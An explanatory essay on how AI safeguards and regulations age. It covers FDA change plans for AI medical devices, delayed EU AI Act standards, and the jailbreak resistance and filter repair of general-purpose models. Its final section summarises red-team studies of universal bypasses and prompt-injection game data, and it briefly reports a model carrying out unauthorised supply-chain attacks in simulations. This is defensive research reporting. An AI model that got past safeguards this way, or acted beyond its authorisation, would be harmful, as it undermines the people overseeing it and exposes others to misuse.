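Retraining on newer data may restore the accuracy. But a significant change generally requires a new submission, because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The median review took 151 days for AI devices cleared this way in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). The maker also needs time to collect the evidence.

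By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and makers generally lock them after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*. Nobody knows how quickly these devices lose accuracy. The FDA's database of adverse events can't show a gradual decline, because makers don't have to report one.

### The three parts of a plan

Congress gave these plans a clear legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already accepted. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan, and its current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

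- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together

The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what the agency expects in each part of a plan. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The list of changes should be short and specific. The maker sets the pass marks in the protocol in advance. If a new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

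The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If it skipped the comparison with the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to be three percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 15 points even though each one passed.

### A patient monitor with an accuracy floor

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The agency leaves the figures blank, so the ones here are invented.

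Suppose the authorised version detects 90 per cent of unstable episodes, and the maker wants to reduce false alarms. The plan allows retraining on more data if false alarms fall significantly and the detection rate stays above a floor of 87 per cent. The maker retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 episodes that its developers have not seen. False alarms fall by a third, and the software detects 89.5 per cent of the episodes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate starts at about 87.5 per cent, just above the floor. The maker can update the label, tell users and release the new version without asking the FDA.

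With only 200 test episodes, the interval would start at about 85 per cent and the update would fail. The plan avoids the wait for an FDA review, but collecting enough cases still takes time.

Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan contains no test of predictions. Prediction may well be the more valuable improvement, since an early warning gives staff more time to act. The maker could presumably release the retrained model for its original purpose while the FDA reviews the new claim.

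A planned change also falls outside the plan if the maker can't follow the protocol, for example because it has to use a different method to establish the correct answers. A maker that releases such a change anyway risks having its device seized.

### Few plans and little evidence of results

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). The two teams probably counted differently, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined.

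Radiology had the most plans in Almarie and colleagues' data, with 15, but it also had 125 of the 168 devices. Only 12 per cent of radiology devices had a plan, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Makers of radiology devices may soon have more reason to use plans. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the FDA recently refused an exemption from 510(k) review for software that helps to detect disease on scans.

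Hospitals can't always find out what a maker has permission to change. Eglovitch reports that 90 per cent of the plans had a public list of the planned changes and 83 per cent had a public description of the protocol.

Dabek and colleagues could not determine why so few makers use plans. One likely reason is that a plan can complicate the first application. If the FDA finds problems with the plan that the maker can't resolve, it may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. This gives a company in a hurry to start selling a reason to withdraw it.

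These figures count plans, not updates made under them. One maker, IMVARIA, has published the results of an update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, from chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the program to detect the disease in more than 30 per cent of patients who had it and rule it out in more than 80 per cent of those who did not. It also set a margin of ten percentage points for any loss compared with version 1.

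| Result in the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 met both requirements. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and the percentages imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the improvement may not be real. The ten-point margin was also generous for a program that originally detected only 41 per cent of cases.

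Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that the plan brought the improvement to patients much sooner, but they did not measure whether patients got better care. There appears to be no published evidence that patients do better when a device has a change plan. Researchers could start by finding out how many updates makers have released under their plans, and how accurate the devices were in hospitals before and after each update.

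### When the tests get old

IMVARIA tested both versions of Fibresolve on the same patients, whose records date from 2005 to 2018. This is a good way to compare the versions, because any difference in the results comes from the software, but it can't show how well either one works with today's scanners and patients. IMVARIA also trained the new part of version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1, so even if the update improved the program, it added no newer evidence.

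Reusing the same test cases can also make later versions suit those cases better than real patients, because developers learn from each result which kinds of change pass, even if they never see the cases. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this and how they will keep their data relevant over time. A sensible plan would keep the old cases for comparing versions and add a sample of recent patients for each update. Collecting that sample would take longer, because doctors have to establish the correct diagnoses first.

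Makers of devices that write text may use another AI model to grade the answers, and this grading can become outdated too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating such graders. The paper proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any update that a maker chose because an AI grader preferred it. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that makers could rerun benchmark tests after changing a generative AI device.

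Better tests would not help with changes that nobody foresaw. In 2019, a company making software that reads chest scans could have planned for new scanners, but it could hardly have planned for COVID-19. The FDA also needs enough detail to judge a change before it happens, so a plan broad enough to cover surprises would probably be too vague to approve. Plans work best for gradual, familiar changes, and an urgent response to a new disease may have to wait for a review.

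### Security patches

Makers don't need a change plan for most security patches. Under FDA guidance from 2016, they can generally release a patch without prior review if its only purpose is to make the device more secure. If the patch also affects how the device diagnoses or treats patients, the maker has to consider whether the patch needs a new submission.

It makes sense to treat security patches and retraining differently. A patch should leave the device's medical results unchanged, and the maker can check this by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Retraining is supposed to change some results, so someone has to judge whether the new ones are better.

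The law that established change plans also requires makers of new devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding security flaws and to supply patches for critical ones as soon as possible. Some makers have blamed the FDA for delays in patching, but the agency has publicly called that claim a myth. Most of the delay comes from the makers' own testing and from installation in hospitals.

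### The European version

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

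*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might argue that "regular retraining on new data" is enough, while a cautious certifier might want a pass mark for every change. The FDA's three-part plan is the most developed model that providers and certifiers could borrow. Certifiers have little experience because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started yet.

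Medical devices must also comply with a separate EU law, which has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". A certifier might therefore accept a planned update under the AI Act but still have to examine it under the device law. If so, the AI Act's exemption would save the maker much less time than an American plan does.

### Certificates that lapse when conditions change

An FDA authorisation doesn't expire when a hospital's patients or scanners change. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that would expire in those cases. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then takes a sample of inputs, adds small random disturbances such as glare or sensor noise, and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if that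 limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The system needs a new certificate after any material update or change in the conditions of use.

The rule about conditions is a useful addition because a device can become unreliable even if nobody changes its software. But somebody has to notice that conditions have changed and decide whether the change is large enough to matter. Levy and Perl suggest automatic monitoring that switches to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range. For a diagnostic program, the fallback could be a doctor reading the scan without the program.

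The number of tests depends on how precise the certificate must be. Levy and Perl use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the required sample as

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance that the true failure rate lies outside it. With a margin of one percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 23,000 inputs, which is feasible for a common kind of scan. Levy and Perl's own example is an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours. If the margin also had to be one in a billion, the formula would require about 2.3 billion billion inputs. Their example is only a proof of concept, and they have not yet certified a real deployed system.

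The method also covers only small disturbances to familiar inputs. A program that reads medical scans could pass easily and still fail on a disease missing from the sample. The calculation assumes that certain scores from the model follow a normal distribution, but this assumption often fails for language models when the disturbance is a typing error.

After a software update, the developer could repeat the test automatically under the same limits, without showing anyone how the model works. This could be much faster than a 151-day review. But if the patients or scanners have changed, the regulator must first decide on the new range of conditions, and the developer may need to collect new cases to represent it.

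## European standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Just over a week before then, the EU published a law postponing them, partly because the technical standards that explain how to meet them were unfinished. A slow procedure had helped delay the legal protection itself, whereas in the earlier cases it delayed a single vaccine, drug or encryption module.

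### How a standard gets legal force

The Act sets aims but leaves the methods open. Article 9, for example, requires a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to reduce the system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Article 8 also requires the provider to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Neither article explains how to judge a risk or who has to find it acceptable. According to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg's (2023) guide to the Act's standards, legislators expected technical experts to fill in such details and update them as the state of the art changed.

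Those experts work through CEN and CENELEC, two private European bodies whose members are national standards organisations. The European Commission asks them for a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The document is then a harmonised standard with legal force, and regulators and courts presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985.

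Companies don't have to use the standard. They can interpret the law themselves and argue that their own methods satisfy it, but they then lose the presumption of conformity. A missing harmonised standard therefore makes compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible, so it is less of an obstacle than a missing FIPS 140 certificate.

### Missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
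| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI meets for the first time |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by 30 April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The final Act appears in the Official Journal |
| April 2025 | The committee misses the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission sets a new deadline of 31 August, which the committee also misses |
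| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC allow the committee to skip a formal vote |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, and the EU postpones the duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

The Commission requested the standards fourteen months before the Act was final. This gave the committee an early start, but the law was still changing while it drafted, and the Commission later had to revise the request to match the final text. The second deadline was unrealistic. Pouget and colleagues cite media reports from May 2025 that the committee expected to finish most of the standards only after August 2026.

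In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. National bodies would still comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry. If the vote was positive, the committee could publish the standard without the usual second vote and leave the comments for the next version.

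The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but only one of the main standards has met that target. The rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The table combines its account with the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards body, and catalogue entries for individual drafts. "pr" marks a draft.

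| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry; German comments closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry since May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry since May; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency, human oversight | In development |
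| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias, quality of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The planned dates come from June 2026 and may have slipped since. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the logging draft reached its enquiry 15 months late, and its *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft was eight months late. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to a code of practice instead.

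### What each step protects

Most of the time went on drafting. According to *AI Risk Management*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, work on the risk management standard began in April 2024 and the draft was ready for enquiry 25 months later. The Commission took only three months to cite the quality management standard after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Abolishing the Commission's final check would therefore save little time.

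Drafting is slow partly because the experts are volunteers. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and many have other jobs. They try to reach unanimity, or at least consensus, before a draft moves on. This stops one company from writing its own product into the rules, but it also lets a determined minority delay the work. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group sometimes ends a dispute by leaving out the controversial material, so the standard may not cover everything the Commission requested.

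The committee also tries to build on international standards, since world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards to keep out foreign products. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how this works for logging, where an international standard contains the technical specification and the European standard refers to it and maps it to the AI Act. This avoids duplicate work, but a delay in the international standard can delay the European one.

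The public enquiry lets people outside the working group look for mistakes. National bodies often want opposite changes, so the experts have to compromise or reject some of the comments. Normally a country whose comments they reject can vote against the standard in the formal vote, which gives the experts a reason to take its objections seriously. Skipping that vote removes this pressure, and the committee can also publish a standard with a fault that somebody pointed out during the enquiry. Companies that follow that standard would have the presumption of compliance once the Commission cited it.

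That makes the Commission's review more important, because it becomes the last check before a standard gains legal force. The Commission used to rely on outside consultants, and often found problems so late that a finished standard needed further revision. For AI it has used its own staff and involved them earlier. Finding a legal problem during drafting takes much less work than sending the document back after two years. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, in reply to an inquiry that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. About a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

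This system had run late before AI. Pouget and colleagues give medical devices and radio equipment as examples, so the novelty of AI can explain only part of the delay.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public should know which organisations the experts work for. The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity, and that its own role is to check the result against the law. CEN and CENELEC say their committee has attracted the widest participation ever in European work on AI standards, including small companies, academics and charities.

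Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the list of participants is not public. The Commission told the group that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The complaint is still plausible, even if everyone acts in good faith, because a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for five years, which most charities can't afford. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

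Some advocates of wider participation argue that it would reduce delay rather than add to it. The committee lacks both people and balanced representation, and paying independent experts would help with both. The small drafting group of October 2025 instead saved time by concentrating the work among existing participants.

The membership matters because some of the questions are not technical. Food scientists can set a limit for lead in a type of food and test samples against it. Pouget and colleagues doubted that AI experts could set similar numerical limits, because high-risk AI is varied and has a short history. The draft on risk management supports their doubt. According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

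Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both programs reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. One company accepts a gap of one percentage point, and the other accepts five. Both could follow the draft's rule on criteria, although the second company might still violate the bias standard or discrimination law. There are good reasons for a standard not to set one number for every kind of AI. But legislators relied on the standards committee to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the committee has largely let companies decide for themselves.

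### The postponement of July 2026

The EU adopted the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026 and published it in its Official Journal on 24 July. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

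The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under that proposal, the duties would have started no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, and nobody can change when the duties start by speeding up or slowing down the committee's work.

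Another argument for delay is that many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties or set up the system for accrediting certifiers. Without standards, companies would also have had to pay for their own interpretations of the law, which is harder for small firms, and regulators in different countries might have reached different conclusions. A company could have spent heavily on one reading of the Act before the eventual standard required something else.

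In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package, which also proposed changes to data protection law. They called it a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities were concerned about the postponement, and in a joint opinion in January 2026 they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

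I find a partial start persuasive because some duties depended less than others on the missing standards. Companies have had a harmonised standard for quality management since October 2026, but the duty it supports won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some of that gap is useful, since Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies need about a year to prepare. Even so, the first duties could have started in late 2027 for reasons specific to them, while the others started at different times, as each became practical.

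The Commission could also have filled the gap itself, since Article 41 of the Act lets it issue "common specifications", official rules that can stand in for a late or inadequate standard. But like the volunteer committee's standards, the common specifications and guidance were late, and the amending law's recitals list their delay among the reasons for the postponement.

The same law shows that a duty can start without a harmonised standard. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law's adoption. A general image generator is also covered if it foreseeably produces such images and its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. According to the recitals, these measures include refusal training and filters, and providers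 should respond when users get around them. Blocking a few kinds of output is a narrower task than meeting all the high-risk duties, but the ban still weakens the argument that companies can't be expected to comply before a standard exists.

### Old systems that stay on the market

For some products, the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before its deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software that enters the market in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

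This exemption spares companies from recertifying products that were legal when they designed them. But it gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged, just as the American rules did for makers of resistance tests. A company that wants to correct a bias in its hiring software may have to bring the whole system into compliance if the correction is a significant change. Competition should limit the problem, because few customers will want an AI product from 2027 for very long. The problem will probably last longest where buyers seldom replace their software.

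The new dates also give companies less time than they seem to. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027 as planned, and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have about three months before the first duties start. For the cybersecurity standard, they would have seven to eight months. Companies can prepare from the drafts, but these may still change. A copy of the German draft on risk management costs at least €173.40, according to DIN.

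### Standards that age slowly and quickly

A late standard may also be out of date when it is published. How much this matters depends on whether the standard describes a process or a test. A process standard tells a company how to organise its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company could use much the same procedures for a simple scoring program and for a large language model.

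Logging is similar. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. An investigator would want this information whatever type of model made the match.

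Test methods are more closely tied to the technology. The committee is drafting one standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and another that classifies computer vision tasks. An international committee is working separately on evaluation methods for language processing. But many current models handle images and text together, and a test that counts how often a program labels photographs correctly would be of little use for a model that answers open questions about them. A test with fixed questions can also become easier once it is public, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not.

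The retained-value formula gives a rough idea of the difference, using guessed half-lives of ten years for a process standard and 18 months for a test method. The lag is based on the logging standard, whose draft went out for comment 18 months before the first duties start. The first two columns use a replacement interval of five years because CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard at least that often.

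| Type of standard | 18-month lag, replaced every 5 years | 6-month lag, replaced every 5 years | 18-month lag, replaced every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Test method | 19% | 31% | 40% |

On these assumptions, a year's delay reduces the value of a process standard by six percentage points and that of a test method by twelve. The test method would lose most of its value even with the shorter lag, because it stays in use for so long. To keep more than 60 per cent of its value, it would need both a six-month lag and yearly replacement, which is far beyond what the committee has managed so far.

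Delaying process standards therefore does harm mainly because no duty applies in the meantime, rather than because the standards become outdated. A logging standard that arrives a year late is still a good one, but nobody can recover the records that systems did not keep during that year.

The draft standard on risk management will stay current partly because it leaves providers to set the difficult numbers. This is also a weakness, because a careless company could follow every step and still accept too much risk, and the text would give a certifier few grounds to object. Test methods go out of date faster because they set specific requirements that a product can fail.

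The cybersecurity draft tries to get some of both advantages. According to iTeh Standards, it gives objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately meets an aim related to a vulnerability. Such criteria could stay useful longer than any list of known attacks. But somebody has to apply them to each new attack, and two certifiers may disagree.

Another option is to put the tests in a separate document that experts can update more often. Resistance testing works this way outside the United States, where a machine that measures accurately can use a new breakpoint at once. The logging standards already separate the technical specification from its link to the law. But the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, and a new edition needs a new citation before it gives companies a presumption of compliance. Splitting the document would therefore save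 time only if the Commission could review small updates quickly.

Meanwhile, an outdated standard can keep protecting the companies that follow it. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. This remedy is useful when a standard has a serious fault, but it does not provide a replacement for an outdated test.

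The committee may have little time to write replacements. It has promised to start on the next version of each accelerated standard as soon as the first is published. The amending law also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, but so far only the one on quality management exists.

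## Safeguards on general-purpose AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can often change a safeguard within hours and generally needs nobody's permission. It doesn't have to wait for a certificate, as the makers of encryption modules do, or for a committee to finish a standard. How much protection remains depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices a failure and whether the repair works.

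### The main safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by giving them many examples and rewarding them for declining. Refusal then depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so improving it takes more training and new tests. Many developers therefore add a filter, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. They can replace the filter without changing the main model. Some also ban accounts that look malicious and pay outsiders to report ways around the safeguards.

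Most people use the leading models on the developer's own servers, so a new filter protects everyone as soon as the developer switches it on, with almost none of the long delay in rolling out software patches. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't repair those copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model and disable its filters.

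A safeguard becomes less effective as attackers find and share ways around it, and when the developer replaces the model with one that behaves differently. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Safeguards adequate for those earlier models might not be enough for GPT-6 Astra.

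### How fast the models are changing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best recent estimate of the pace of model improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

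The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

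If safeguards wore out only because models changed, doubling the pace of change would halve their protection half-life. Suppose a safeguard has a half-life of 12 months, takes one month to put into use and stays in use for six. The retained-value formula gives 80 per cent. If the half-life were six months, the formula would give 64 per cent, and the developer would have to replace the safeguard every two months to get back to 80 per cent.

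But METR measured what models can do, not how quickly their safeguards fail. AISI found almost no relationship between models' general ability and how well they resisted attacks, so faster progress may not make safeguards easier to defeat. It does make each failure more dangerous, because the model can do more, and it gives developers less time to fit safeguards to each new model.

### Forty times as much work for an expert

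AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal bypass, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. In one test, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat a system's safeguards against biological misuse. In a second test, on a system released six months later, this took more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

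AISI compared only two unnamed systems, possibly from different developers, on one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Progress was much more limited for other kinds of misuse and for some other systems. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's testers, said a bypass took five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content.

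A newer result suggests that strong protection may be spreading beyond biology. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reported in May that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. This was a single test on a different system, so it doesn't establish a trend.

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. One bypass took 10 minutes because it used a weakness that was already public, whereas another, which had to be new, took seven hours. These times measure the first attacker's work, and later attackers may only have to copy the result. A developer therefore gains little from making new bypasses harder to find if it leaves published ones open for months.

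### A filter updated six times

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. When Sangfor's staff confirm that something harmful has got past the filter, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The same job took 40 to 90 hours by hand.

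From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them. Ming and colleagues studied six in detail. Three disguised familiar harmful requests, and the other three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had not learned to recognise. The table gives the filter's score on each, out of 100. The score falls when the filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text.

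| Threat, in order of repair | Original filter | Just before its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

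The original filter averages 58 on these threats, and the final version averages 98. This gap exaggerates how fast an unchanged filter becomes less effective overall, because Sangfor picked threats that were getting past it. On six public tests of ordinary harmful content, the original filter did about as well as the final one.

The middle column shows that just before the update for each threat, the filter scored on average only about six points higher on that threat than the original filter had. Learning to stop one threat did little to prepare the filter for the next, so Sangfor has to keep finding new threats and repairing the filter. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat. Sangfor collects at least 30 examples before it starts a repair, and if the repair takes only a day, finding those examples may be most of the delay.

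### What happened after players repaired their defences

Little public data exists on how well repairs hold up against persistent attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player wrote instructions for a language model to protect an imaginary bank account, and tried to get other players' models to grant access. After players changed a breached defence, attacks from the same family succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent before. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25 per cent of the time before the change and 26 per cent after it, so the attacks had not become weaker in general.

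The 52 and 22 per cent figures come from different sets of breaches, because many accounts faced such attacks only before or only after the change. For the 218 breaches with attacks in both periods, success fell from 54 to 24 per cent, almost the same drop. The setting is a bigger reason for caution, because the data run from June 2023 to February 2024, the defenders were players writing instructions rather than companies training filters, and 78 per cent of attacks on other players were against GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date.

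Most breaches led to no repair. Players changed their defence within a week after only 21 per cent of breaches, mainly because many didn't come back to the game. Those who did come back changed it after 78 per cent of breaches. A company with paying customers has more reason than these players to return, but someone who has set up a small chatbot and moved on may not.

Players improved more at blocking the attack that had just breached their defence than at blocking variations on it. Compared with other players' results, the success rate of the exact text that had caused the breach fell by 47 percentage points against the repaired defence. For the text's family, which Chen and colleagues defined as a group of texts with similar wording, the success rate fell by 25 points, or by 17 points under a looser definition.

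### Repairing a whole class of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculated how much difference broader repairs could make. Suppose 1,000 attacks work against a model. In each round of testing, the developer draws one of the 1,000 at random and repairs it if it still works. The first round always finds something to repair. When only one working attack is left, each round has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, so the last repair alone takes 1,000 rounds on average. For N attacks, the expected total is

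N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

With N = 1,000, that is about 7,485 rounds. The first 900 repairs take about 2,300 rounds, and the last 100 take the other 5,200.

If the attacks fall into 20 equal classes, each exploiting one underlying weakness, and a repair closes a whole class, the same formula with N = 20 gives about 72 rounds, roughly a hundredth of the time. No realistic increase in the speed of single repairs would save as much time.

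The calculation assumes that every repair works and that no later update undoes it. If each repair had a 50% chance of closing its class, the total would double to 144 rounds. Differences in how common the classes are present a greater problem. A class that testers come across once in 1,000 rounds takes 1,000 rounds to find on average, however good the repair is. Testers should therefore look for unusual kinds of attack instead of collecting more examples of common ones.

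*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that broad repairs are possible in practice. Le and colleagues tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its prompts after each failure. The attacker succeeded in 50 per cent of cases against an undefended model, and two fixed defences reduced this only to 40 and 35 per cent. A third defence turned each successful attack into a general rule that the model could consult when a similar request arrived. This reduced the success rate to 7.8 per cent.

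The advantage was smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On one of them, the best fixed defence let through 10.1 per cent of attacks and the general rules 8.5 per cent. The rules can also slightly hinder legitimate work. In one set of harmless tasks, the first model's score fell from 67 to 63 per cent.

### What the NIST theorem proves

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust" against prompts written to defeat it. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

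The theorem itself is narrower than the announcement. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker C, which returns 1 only when it has a true statement T and a valid proof p of it. The theorem is that for any checker there is a truth T, concerning the prompts that a policy forbids, such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The checker can't verify T from any proof, where T is the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" and x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so T must be true of some forbidden prompts. But if the checker could confirm T for a large n, a program shorter than n could search for the first confirmed prompt and print it, which would contradict T.

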